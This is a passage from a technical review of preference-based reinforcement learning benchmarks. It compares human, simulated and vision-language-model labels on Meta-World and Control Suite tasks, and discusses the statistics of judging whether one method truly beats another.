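The mixed result agrees with older work outside the two suites. Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated ones on eight robotics tasks from OpenAI Gym. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did better. People were asked to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move.

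Similar hints did harm in some Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, human labels worked better than simulated ones only in Beamrider. They worked about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The paper attributes the worse results to labellers who tried to reward steps towards the goal and ended up teaching the wrong reward. Learning in Montezuma's Revenge was also very sensitive to labelling errors.

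The 2023 study that introduced Preference Transformer collected labels on D4RL tasks from both experts and a program. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study found frequent disagreement between the two, which suggests that simulated labels can mislead. The human labels on pen-turning that contradicted the task reward more than half the time probably come from the Preference Transformer study.

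In most of these studies, researchers gave participants a description of good behaviour, often close to the task reward. For example, Muslimani and Taylor told participants in a pole-balancing study that the clip where the pole swings higher is better, and that rapid spinning is usually worse than hardly moving. Such experiments test how well people can apply someone else's criterion, and are less informative about users with their own goals.

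### Who labelled the recent Meta-World data

In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 100 human labels per task on Meta-World for a reward model that processes states and actions separately before combining them. They say they gathered the labels "ourselves", which does not make clear whether they also did the labelling. *PrefMoE* reuses these labels for five tasks and reports ten annotators. Taranovic and colleagues, by contrast, state that none of their human labellers was an author.

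Here are the average success rates that *PrefMoE* reports over the five tasks, with five seeds:

| Reward model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain | 62.7% |
| RIME, adapted to fixed data | 62.5% |
| PrefMMT | 73.4% |
| PrefMoE | 74.6% |

PrefMoE and PrefMMT perform too similarly to rank, since each leads on some tasks, but both do much better than the plain model. RIME's filter brought no gain, although it had helped a great deal on Button Press when a program flipped labels at random. The paper suggests that these human labels contain few random errors, so the filter mostly discards honest judgements on close calls. That is plausible, but the earlier result came from online training, so the labels aren't the only difference.

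Another experiment in the paper supports the same idea. On D4RL locomotion tasks with crowd labels, PrefMMT scored 77.4 and RIME 67.3. When the experimenters simulated errors by flipping another 30% of the labels at random, PrefMMT fell to 57.0 and RIME to 59.8, reversing their order.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, also combine human labels with random flips, but their main experiments use only D4RL, not Meta-World. Their method, SARA, encodes all the preferred clips as a single vector and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles it. The human labels come from the studies that introduced Preference Transformer and DPPO. With no flips, SARA scored highest on three of six tasks. Its advantage is steadier performance when labels are wrong, though the errors in that test are simulated.

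### Whether the order of methods survives

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are suitable for developing methods and testing their parts. Their study can't establish this because it includes only one learning method, and a benchmark is useful if it ranks methods correctly. The ranking could stay the same after a large drop in every score or change after a small one. For example, if method A scores 0.91 and method B scores 0.85 with simulated labels, and human labels lower A's score by 0.11 and B's by only 0.02, then B is the better choice when a person provides the labels, with 0.83 against 0.80.

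The best evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained two kinds of reward model with three offline algorithms on D4RL, using both crowd labels and labels generated by a program. The crowd was about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers showed them five worked examples and discarded labels from workers who did badly on a set of expert-labelled pairs. On a driving task, this procedure raised the crowd's agreement with experts to 98%, so these labellers were unusually well trained.

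The table gives normalised scores averaged over three seeds for a plain reward model and one based on Preference Transformer. CQL and TD3BC are two more pessimistic offline algorithms.

| Tasks and algorithm | Program, plain | Program, transformer | Crowd, plain | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion, CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
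| Locomotion, TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Ant in a maze, IQL | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Ant in a maze, CQL | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Ant in a maze, TD3BC | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand, TD3BC | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The transformer is ahead in four of the nine rows with the program's labels and in eight with the crowd's. Most of the four reversals are small, and there are only three seeds, but all four are in the transformer's favor, and the one for locomotion with TD3BC is large.

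There is good reason to expect this pattern, because the program adds up a reward for each step, which is exactly the assumption behind a plain reward model. People watch the whole clip, and a fall or a success near the end can change how they see the rest. Errorless labels may therefore make plain reward models look better than they would with human labels. The Meta-World results fit this explanation. With simulated labels on Choi and colleagues' datasets, Preference Transformer and the plain model scored about the same, whereas PrefMMT beat the plain model by 11 points with human labels. But PrefMMT is a different transformer, and the datasets also differ.

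D4RL is poorly suited to comparing human and simulated labels, because agents do well on several of its datasets with any reward. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues used the Control Suite's walker and had people compare clips on speed, stride, torso height, use of the legs and "humanness", for which the suite has no formula.

Choi and colleagues come closest to a ranking on Meta-World. One author gave 200 labels for each of three ways of collecting comparisons on Button Press Topdown: independent pairs, LiRE's ranked list, and SeqRank, which compares each new clip with an earlier one and builds only short ranked lists. The table shows the success rates alongside those from simulated labels on the same task.

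| Method and preference formula | Program, 500 queries | One author, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential | 9.6% | 38.0% |
| SeqRank, exponential | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| Independent pairs, linear | 36.9% | 43.3% |
| SeqRank, linear | 54.9% | 74.1% |
| Ranked list, linear (LiRE) | 67.2% | 90.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, which is encouraging. However, the author labelled a new dataset, so the columns differ in recorded behaviour and number of queries as well as in who gave the labels. The author also had a stake in the result and knew how the task reward works.

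The user study by Muslimani and Taylor has more independent labellers. Sixteen people took part, seven on Pendulum-swingup and twelve on Cartpole-swingup, with three doing both. In these two Control Suite tasks, the agent has to swing a pole up and balance it. Each participant labelled clips for one run of PEBBLE and one run of PEBBLE with SDP, the head start from random behaviour, with a budget of only 40 or 48 queries per run. SDP significantly improved either the final score or the learning speed on both tasks, and on Cartpole it performed about as well with human labels as with simulated ones.

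Each person taught both methods, so differences between people largely cancel out in the comparison. (The paper calls this a between-subjects design, but the usual name is within-subjects.) The comparison can't show that SDP works equally well for everyone. On Pendulum, agents taught by people with a computer science background scored 642 on average, and agents taught by the other participants scored 328. With seven participants, even a difference this large wasn't statistically significant.

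None of these studies ranks several methods on either suite under both human and simulated labels while keeping the task, data and budget the same. The user study compares only two methods, and the LiRE test changes the dataset. Such comparisons are rare partly because human studies are rare. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their methods with people other than the authors. The PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net, QPA and RIME papers did not.

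The missing experiment would be feasible offline, because methods that accept a given set of pairs can share the same labels. Labelling 500 pairs on each of Choi and colleagues' eight main Meta-World tasks takes 4,000 answers. In the pole-balancing study, a session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. If it covered both methods on Cartpole, each query took 38 to 56 seconds, including the instructions and any waiting. At 45 seconds each, 4,000 answers would take one person 50 hours, about a sixth of the time the walker study took for a single method.

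## Labels from vision-language models

Human labels are slow to collect, so some studies get theirs from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *RL-VLM-F* (2024), set the pattern that most later work follows. Each query has four steps:

1. The simulator renders images of the agent's behaviour, and the algorithm picks two at random.
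2. The model receives both images and the goal in words. It describes each image and compares how well they achieve the goal.
3. A second prompt contains that description and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The algorithm discards the −1 answers and fits the reward model to the rest.

Wang and colleagues ask a vision-language model for comparisons rather than direct scores because the scores can be noisy and inconsistent. Their method matched or beat training on labels from the task reward in six of seven tasks.

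Each segment here is a single image. That suits most Meta-World tasks, where the position of an object shows how much of the task is done. But an image doesn't show speed, so on Walker-walk, a walker that is standing still can look the same as one that is walking.

Later methods vary this approach. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains a policy on the vision-language model's labels without a reward model. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ratings instead of comparisons, and *VLP* (2025) trains a dedicated model to compare videos.

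### A labeller that doesn't see the score

When a vision-language model provides the labels, they no longer come from the same formula as the final score. In the earlier window-opening example, an errorless simulated labeller preferred a half-open window with the hand on it to an open window with the hand out of the way. A vision-language model given the goal of opening the window would probably prefer the open window, which is also the outcome counted as success.

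This makes any figure for label accuracy harder to interpret, because most studies count an answer as right if it agrees with the task reward or a similar formula. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses its own formula, which compares the object's distance from its goal and uses the gripper only to break ties. The open window is the right answer under that formula but the wrong one under Meta-World's dense reward.

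The separation isn't complete either, since researchers can put their knowledge of the task into the prompt. *CoRe* (2026), which follows RL-VLM-F's settings, describes the goal of Sweep Into as minimising the distance between a green cube and the hole, which is close to a reward formula in words. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tell the model to judge Button Press by how much of the button's grey shaft is still exposed, and to consider the robot's fingertips only in a tie. They also positioned the camera separately for each task and made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view. They needed several trials to find tasks and camera settings that worked, and the models they tried struggled with scenes involving grasping.

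### How often the labels are right

Small models can perform close to chance on Meta-World. Müller and Kudenko tested the 16-billion-parameter model Ovis2 on 100 images per task from successful episodes. They asked it about every pair in both orders, which gave 10,000 answers per task. Its accuracy was 59% on Button Press, 55% on Window Open, 48% on Drawer Open and 48% on Door Open.

Ovis2 chose the second image in 81% to 94% of its answers, depending on the task. On Window Open, it saw each of the 4,950 pairs in both orders and chose the first image only 639 times. A consistent judgment requires choosing the first image in exactly one of the two orders, so Ovis2 can have been consistent on at most 639 pairs. It gave inconsistent answers on at least 87% of them.

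The consistent answers were much more accurate than the answers overall. A contradictory pair contributes one right answer and one wrong one, so if every pair were contradictory, 4,950 answers would be right. About 5,470 were right, which means that consistently right pairs outnumbered consistently wrong ones by about 520. At most 639 pairs were consistent, so at least 90% of them must have been right. Asking in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would therefore give a small set of fairly clean labels on this task. These images came from successful episodes, and early training produces clumsier behaviour that is probably harder to compare.

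Li and colleagues, who designed the structured error types described earlier, tested three sizes of another model, Qwen 2.5 VL, on Meta-World's Soccer task and on Cart Pole, a simple balancing task from outside the two suites. For comparison, they trained agents on labels with the same share of random errors.

| Model size | Cart Pole: wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, random errors | Soccer: wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, random errors |
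|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

No agent solved Soccer with either kind of error. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball, which would make labelling harder for a human too.

On Cart Pole, the agent learned from the smallest model's labels even though nearly half of them were wrong, while random errors at the same rate ruined training. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's mistakes were on similar images, where a wrong label does little damage. The errors on Soccer also clustered on similar images, but the agent still failed.

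The two larger models had only one seed each, so their returns can't be compared. With random errors on Soccer, the agent scored 362 when 35.6% of labels were wrong and 3 when 29.6% were wrong. Fewer errors shouldn't make an agent that much worse, so the difference is probably luck. Li and colleagues also suggest that the agent learned Cart Pole faster with labels from the smallest model than with labels from the larger ones, but this is based on the same single runs.

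### Combining several answers

In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to improve labels by querying GPT-4o more than once, with both images and text. GPT-4o compares selected frames from each clip and, separately, the states and actions written out as text. The text can show motion that a still image doesn't show, which matters for the two Control Suite tasks in the study, Walker-walk and Hopper-stand.

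PRIMT asks each question several times with the clips in random order and takes the most common answer, so a model that always picks the second clip will tend to split its votes. The method calculates its confidence by averaging the model's stated confidence with the share of votes for the winning answer. If four of five answers agree and their average stated confidence is 0.9, the confidence is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$.

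When the frames and the text lead to different labels, PRIMT gives more weight to the frames if the clips look different and to the text if their movements differ in smoothness. It returns "undecided" when confidence in both labels is low.

PRIMT's labels agreed with the task reward more often than RL-VLM-F's and were less often undecided. The paper charts these shares but doesn't give the percentages where it discusses them. Agents trained with PRIMT generally did about as well as agents trained on task-reward labels, and better on Sweep Into.

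The comparison with RL-VLM-F doesn't isolate the quality of the labeller, because the two methods label different clips. Before training starts, PRIMT uses a language model to write programs that attempt the task, and adds clips of the resulting behaviour to the pool. Sensible attempts are easy to tell from flailing, and without these extra clips, PRIMT's labels were undecided more often. Versions of PRIMT that kept the extra clips but left out the repeated votes or the rules for settling disagreements produced less accurate labels, and their agents did worse on the two tasks tested. These results are better evidence for combining answers.

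### The "human" labels in PrefVLM

Another approach uses easily obtained labels where they seem reliable and gets better ones elsewhere. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PrefVLM. Its easily obtained labels come from LIV, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. For each 50-step segment, PrefVLM adds up the similarity between the task description and each image, then labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

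PrefVLM then applies RIME's filter. RIME leaves out labels that are suspect but not clearly wrong, but PrefVLM sends some of those queries to a "human". It uses the answers to train both the reward model and a few extra layers on top of LIV.

On five Meta-World tasks with five seeds, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. PrefVLM needed only 500 when it started from a version of LIV already adapted to a related task. LIV's labels alone didn't work, and filtering them without any human labels didn't help much. That fits the earlier finding that RIME's filter handles systematic errors poorly.

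The human labels were almost certainly simulated. Ghosh and colleagues describe no participants, instructions or labelling interface. Their main comparison includes PrefVLM with 1,000 labels and PEBBLE with 1,000 and with 2,000, which would require 100,000 answers over five tasks and five seeds. At 4 seconds each, these would take about 111 hours, and researchers would normally report who did that much labelling.

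The follow-up paper also suggests that the better labels come from the task reward, though neither paper states this outright. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same method under the name ROVED, and now calls these labels "oracle feedback". The project page lists 25,000 of them for PEBBLE on Drawer Open. With five seeds, a person would need 139 hours to provide the labels for that one curve. PEBBLE experiments usually take their labels from the task reward.

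PrefVLM's result should therefore be read as a saving of up to half the *simulated* labels on these tasks. ROVED reports saving 50% to 80%, with the largest saving on Drawer Open, where it used 5,000 labels. Neither figure measures how much human effort the method would save. The filter sends people the queries on which LIV and the reward model disagree, and if people also find those queries hard, their answers will be less reliable than a program's.

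In a separate test, ROVED used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the better labels and did as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. Gemini took about 5 seconds per query, roughly as long as the contractors in the 2017 study, while ROVED's other labeller took under 0.009 seconds.

### A newer model on three tasks

Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched off. They chose this 2026 model partly for its low cost. They trained agents on three Meta-World tasks for 100,000 steps, with five seeds. After the exploration phase, they gave the model four queries for every 500 steps, or 728 in total.

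They also had the model rank three, four or five images at a time. A ranking of four implies six pairwise comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four images, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. The table shows success rates. The "oracle" is presumably an agent trained using the task reward, though the paper doesn't define it.

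| Source of labels | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, two prompts each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one prompt each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

On Drawer Open, the model's labels worked as well as the oracle's. On the other two tasks they did far worse, even with custom cameras and detailed prompts. The second prompt in RL-VLM-F doubled the number of calls to the model without a clear benefit. Rankings looked slightly better on the two harder tasks, but the results varied too much between seeds to show a real advantage.

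The low scores don't necessarily mean the labels were wrong. The paper reports success rates but not label accuracy, and 728 comparisons of single images is very few next to the 20,000 in the Gemini test. On Door Close, success rose from 25% to 62% when the number of rankings per round increased from one to five, although with only three seeds.

Choosing images from different stages of the task also helped. In another three-seed test on Drawer Open, with one ranking of three images per round, this raised success to 93%, from 27% with images picked at random. The result makes sense if the vision-language model's mistakes are mostly on similar images. In B-Pref, where the labeller made no errors, the best rules picked pairs that were hard for the reward model to separate. A vision-language model may instead need queries with images that are easy to tell apart.

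The choice of model still matters a great deal. In preliminary tests by Katkuri and colleagues, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, led to 0% success on Reach, which only requires moving the hand to a point.

### What a benchmark has to fix

Several papers include RL-VLM-F as a baseline, but the labeller behind the name differs:

| Study | Model | Input | Other differences |
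|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Single images | 20,000 queries |
| Wang and colleagues, PRIMT | GPT-4o | Selected frames | PRIMT's prompts |
| Müller and Kudenko | Ovis2 | Single images | Agent also receives a reward for success |
| Katkuri and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Single images | 728 queries, custom cameras, transparent robot |

Results can change even with the same model and code. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* reran the original RL-VLM-F code with Gemini 1.5 Pro and got similar results on Sweep Into and Drawer Open but lower ones on Soccer. The difference could come from the labels or from the training runs, and we can't tell which without the original labels.

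A repeatable benchmark would have to fix at least four things:

- **The model version.** A company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, so a model with downloadable weights is safer. A cheaper version isn't a neutral substitute: replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini cut PRIMT's costs by 94% but lowered its performance by 16% to 26%.
- **The prompt.** This includes the wording of the goal, the order of the images, the number of repeated questions, the reasoning setting and the treatment of unclear answers.
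- **The images.** The camera, resolution and rendering all matter. Müller and Kudenko, for example, removed the coloured markers for the goal and gripper because they might distract the model.
- **The labels themselves.** Researchers should publish every answer together with the images or clips it refers to, including the undecided ones.

For a fixed dataset, published labels are enough to repeat the reward learning exactly, even if the vision-language model is no longer available. Online experiments are harder to repeat because a new agent produces new images, which need new labels. A benchmark could include a fixed test set of image pairs, each presented in both orders, with the original model's labels. Researchers could then check whether their labeller gives the same labels before using it to train an agent.

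## Whether a difference between two methods is real

Two training runs of the same method get different scores even with the same labeller, task and code. A comparison between two methods therefore has to show that the gap between their scores is larger than chance alone would produce.

### Why scores vary between runs

Each run starts from random network weights, the agent explores partly at random, and episodes often begin in random positions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) adds that even a fixed seed may not reproduce a run, because some software and hardware doesn't give exactly the same result twice. Preference learning adds more randomness because the algorithm picks its queries from a random batch of clips.

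In online training, luck in the first queries can affect which clips are compared later. Suppose the first 100 queries in one Walker-walk run include several clips of the walker stumbling forwards. The labels favour those clips, the agent learns to move forwards, and the second session compares attempts at walking. In another run, the first clips only show different ways of falling. That agent learns to stand, and its second session compares ways of standing. Both runs have the same query budget, but the second may use half of it before the walker takes a step. Metcalf and colleagues point out that their agents no longer shared clips after the first round of labels. In offline training, an unlucky set of queries still gives a poor reward model, but it doesn't change which clips are available later. Measuring how much of the variation comes from queries would require repeating runs with the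 same starting weights and different candidate clips.

Luck matters most when a method is close to failing. Li and colleagues, in their study of structured label errors, give these returns for PEBBLE on Walker-walk, with five runs at each rate of random errors:

| Wrong labels | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 87 |
| 20% | 563 | 208 |
| 30% | 535 | 281 |
| 40% | 127 | 66 |

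At 10% nearly every run learns to walk, and at 40% none does. In between, some runs learn and others don't, so the scores vary more. Small query budgets probably have the same effect, which would make PEBBLE's score least reliable at the budgets where new methods tend to look best.

### Measuring the variation

Suppose that five runs have returns of 200, 500, 600, 700 and 900 (made-up numbers). Their mean is 580. The *standard deviation* describes how far single runs fall from the mean:

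$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}{n-1}} \approx 259$$

The *standard error* describes how far the mean itself would typically move if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{259}{\sqrt 5} \approx 116$$

The number after a ± sign in a paper may be either the standard deviation or the standard error. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error, and this ratio grows with more runs because only the standard error shrinks.

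A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, across repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges contain the true mean. The *bootstrap* produces one by resampling, which means drawing five scores from the original five, with repeats allowed, and taking their mean. One draw might be 200, 200, 600, 700 and 900, with a mean of 520. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the means form the interval, which here runs from 360 to 780. The textbook interval based on the t-distribution is much wider, from about 260 to 900.

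The bootstrap interval is probably too narrow. It treats the five scores as the full range of possible outcomes, which is a poor approximation with so few scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore pool several tasks. Their *stratified* bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task and then computes one overall score. On 26 Atari games, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. B-Pref reports each task separately, so each of its bootstrap intervals uses ten scores.

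Ten runs can be too few for one task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% interval from ten runs of a standard algorithm on a small navigation task. Four of the intervals did not contain the average of 250 runs. In that example, the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals.

The *interquartile mean*, B-Pref's main score, is 600 for the five returns above: it leaves out 200 and 900 and averages the other three. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for scores pooled across tasks, because one extreme result barely affects it and detecting an improvement takes fewer runs than with the median.

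On a single task, the interquartile mean can hide failures. Suppose method A reaches 90% success on Sweep Into in all ten runs, while method B reaches 90% in eight runs and 0% in two. Both have an interquartile mean of 90%, although their ordinary means are 90% and 72%. Someone with enough labels for only one run would want to know about B's one-in-five chance of failure.

### One published comparison

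Li and colleagues trained RIME on Quadruped-walk with 10% of labels wrong. With random errors the average return was 575.12 (standard deviation 270.34), and with one of their hybrid error types it was 523.06 (163.73), with five runs each. They count this as a case where the hybrid errors were harder. The gap is 52 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{270.34^2}{5} + \frac{163.73^2}{5}} \approx 141$$

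The gap is about a third of its standard error. Its 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors each way, rather than the usual 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviations. The interval runs from about −290 to 390, so the hybrid errors could be much more or much less harmful than random ones. These runs don't show whether the two conditions differ or are equal. That is one reason Agarwal and colleagues advise against verdicts of "significant" or "not significant" and prefer to report the interval.

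How many seeds would it take? Let $d$ be the true gap. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, each condition needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 99{,}891}{52.06^2} \approx 290$$

With half as many seeds, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 50%. The estimate of 290 seeds per condition could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the standard deviations come from five runs. Nobody is likely to train 580 agents to find out whether a 52-point gap is real, and there would be little reason to. A gap of 150 points would need about 35 seeds per condition, and one of 300 points about 10.

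Five runs can be enough when the scores vary less. On Button Press, also with 10% errors, RIME's return was 3,806 (115) with random errors and 3,257 (170) with errors on similar clips. The gap is 549, with a standard error of 92 and an interval from about 330 to 770, so errors on similar clips clearly did more harm than random ones.

Counting wins across conditions can also mislead. On Quadruped-walk with 10% errors, all eight structured error types gave a lower average than random errors. These eight comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same five random-error runs. If all nine conditions were equal, the random-error average would be the highest one time in nine, not the one time in 256 expected from independent comparisons. Even the largest of the eight gaps, 249 points, has a standard error of 145.

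The same problem affects well-known Control Suite results outside preference learning. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published scores on six of the suite's tasks and found that most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. They concluded that many of the reported gains came from randomness in the experiments.

### Two meanings of "normalised return"

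In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues report a single ratio, taken at the end of learning. Metcalf and colleagues instead average the ratio over training:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{return of the preference-trained agent at } t}{\text{return of the reference agent at } t}$$

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, the later REED paper, uses this second formula too, but cites B-Pref for it.

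The two versions can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In this made-up example, method A learns quickly and then stalls, while B starts slowly and ends higher:

| Training step | Reference return | A's return | B's return | A's ratio | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 200 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 200,000 | 600 | 480 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 300,000 | 900 | 720 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
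| 400,000 | 900 | 720 | 810 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 500,000 | 900 | 720 | 855 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Average ratio** | | | | **0.84** | **0.69** |

B has the higher final ratio, 0.95 to 0.80, but A has the higher average. The average depends heavily on the start of training, when the reference agent still performs poorly. A's lead of 140 points at step 100,000 is a difference of 0.70 in the ratio, while B's lead of 135 points at the end is a difference of only 0.15.

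Both are reasonable measures. The average is higher when a method learns quickly, and the final ratio measures how well the policy performs at the end of training. A paper should say which one it uses, and ideally report both.

The ± figures in the study by Metcalf and colleagues need care as well. The table's caption describes its scores as covering ten seeds, but the figures in brackets can't be the variation between seeds. For standing with simulated labels, they are 0.19 up to step 190,000, 0.03 after that, and 0.21 for the whole run. Each seed's overall average is 38% its early average and 62% its late one, so the variation between seeds could be at most

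$$0.38 \times 0.19 + 0.62 \times 0.03 \approx 0.09$$

Including the rise in score over time in the calculation gives the printed 0.21, and the other five sets of figures fit this explanation too. On the walking task, the whole-run scores are 0.71 (0.14) with the crowd's labels and 0.77 (0.25) with the program's. Readers can't use the bracketed figures to judge whether the 0.06 gap is due to chance. The later REED paper uses the same formula, so its ± figures may have the same problem.

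### PEBBLE's score on one task in five papers

If results carried over between papers, PEBBLE's score on a task as common as Walker-walk should be easy to look up.

| Study | Wrong labels | Queries | Runs | PEBBLE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | None, or one of five imperfect labellers | 500 to 2,000 | 10 | Final ratio, in charts only |
| The later REED paper | None | 50 | 10 | Average ratio 0.21 |
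| The later REED paper | None | 500 | 10 | Average ratio 0.74 |
| Metcalf and colleagues (PEBBLE with REED) | None | 1,000 | 10 | Average ratio 0.77 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10% | 500 | 5 | Return 749 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 30% | 1,000 | 10 | Return 431 |
| Li and colleagues | 10% | 1,000 | 5 | Return 864 |
| Li and colleagues | 30% | 1,000 | 5 | Return 535 |

These figures come from new runs of PEBBLE, not from its original paper. The later REED paper used the B-Pref code, and Li and colleagues used the RIME code. With 1,000 queries, B-Pref, Metcalf and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all spread the labels over ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart, so the labelling schedule doesn't explain the differences between those three.

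The query budget explains some of the other differences. PEBBLE's average ratio rises from 0.21 with 50 queries to 0.74 with 500. With 10% of labels wrong, Li and colleagues got a higher return than Cheng and colleagues, but they used twice as many queries.

In the comparison with 30% of the preference labels wrong, the two methods have the same budget, and Li and colleagues' average is 104 points higher. The standard error of that average alone is 126 points, so chance could explain the gap.

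Luck is less likely to explain why the two papers disagree about RIME in the same condition. Li and colleagues found a 172-point lead for PEBBLE with a standard error of 149, which isn't enough by itself to show that PEBBLE is better. But Cheng and colleagues found a 310-point lead for RIME, so the two results are 482 points apart, more than three times that standard error. Either both studies had unusual runs, or their setups differed in some way that affected the two methods differently.

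Training length can change an average ratio even if the agent stays the same. Metcalf and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with 1,000 labels and got 0.77 from PEBBLE with REED. The later REED paper reports 0.86 for the same kind of REED objective with only 500 labels. In the first study, the ratio averaged 0.54 during labelling and 0.91 afterwards. If training had continued to a million steps at 0.91, the overall average would have been 0.84. A longer run could therefore explain much of the difference.

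Results on Sweep Into are even harder to compare, because the papers use three different units. The later REED paper reports an average ratio of 0.28 for PEBBLE with 10,000 errorless labels. Cheng and colleagues report a PEBBLE success rate of 19%, averaged over error rates of up to 30%. Li and colleagues report a PEBBLE return of 850 at a 10% error rate, with a standard deviation of 934. Converting one of these into another would require the original runs. Returns also depend on the version of the Meta-World reward.

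Scores are comparable only within a study, even for the same baseline. An older paper's PEBBLE score can still be a rough check that a rerun isn't broken, if the labels, budget, training length and formula all match.

### Tuning with a reward the user wouldn't have

When Lee and colleagues tuned PrefPPO for B-Pref's Meta-World tasks, they chose among four intervals between labelling sessions and five session sizes, or 20 combinations. They don't say which score they used to choose, but all the performance scores in the benchmark come from the task reward or the success condition.

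A real user would have neither. Trying each of the 20 combinations once, with 20,000 queries each, would also require 400,000 new answers. At 4 seconds per answer, that would take about 444 hours.

Tuning also inflates scores when the experimenter reports the same runs that were used to choose the settings. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good and each gets five runs, with a standard deviation of 200 points between runs. Each setting's average then has a standard error of 89 points, and the highest of the 20 averages will be about 167 points too high on average. If the new method gets 20 tries and the baseline keeps its default settings, the new method will appear to lead by about 167 points on average without being any better. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this error, but not the real advantage of tuning with the hidden reward as a guide.

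The later REED paper instead kept the settings from each method's original paper. That avoids favouring the new method by tuning it more than the old ones, but settings chosen for one budget may work badly with another. An experimenter could also tune on some tasks and report results only on others. This is closer to the user's situation, since a user can borrow settings from a simulated task but can't check them against a hidden reward.

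### Choosing tasks and budgets afterwards

Reporting only the best-looking budget for each task can make one of two equally good methods look better. If an experimenter compares two such methods at three budgets on each of six tasks, and each comparison is a coin flip, the new method leads at one or more budgets on a given task with probability 7/8. Reporting only the new method's best budget for each task will then show it ahead on all six with probability $(7/8)^6$, or about 45%. With one budget per task, fixed in advance, the probability is 1.6%.

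None of this shows that any particular paper chose its budgets this way. But budgets vary so much between studies that a reader can't rule it out unless the paper explains its choice or reports results for several budgets.

Using several measures has a similar effect. Muslimani and Taylor tested both the final return and the area under the learning curve, and counted an improvement in either as a gain for SDP, so each comparison had two chances to show one. Still, if SDP had no effect, their 5% threshold would produce about two false gains in 36 comparisons, and they found 23 gains. The overall benefit is therefore convincing, though a few individual gains may not be real. Their finding that SDP never did significant harm is weaker, because tests with five seeds would miss many moderate losses.

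### What to report

1. Publish the score of every run. Readers can then calculate any interval they want, and can see failures that an interquartile mean leaves out.
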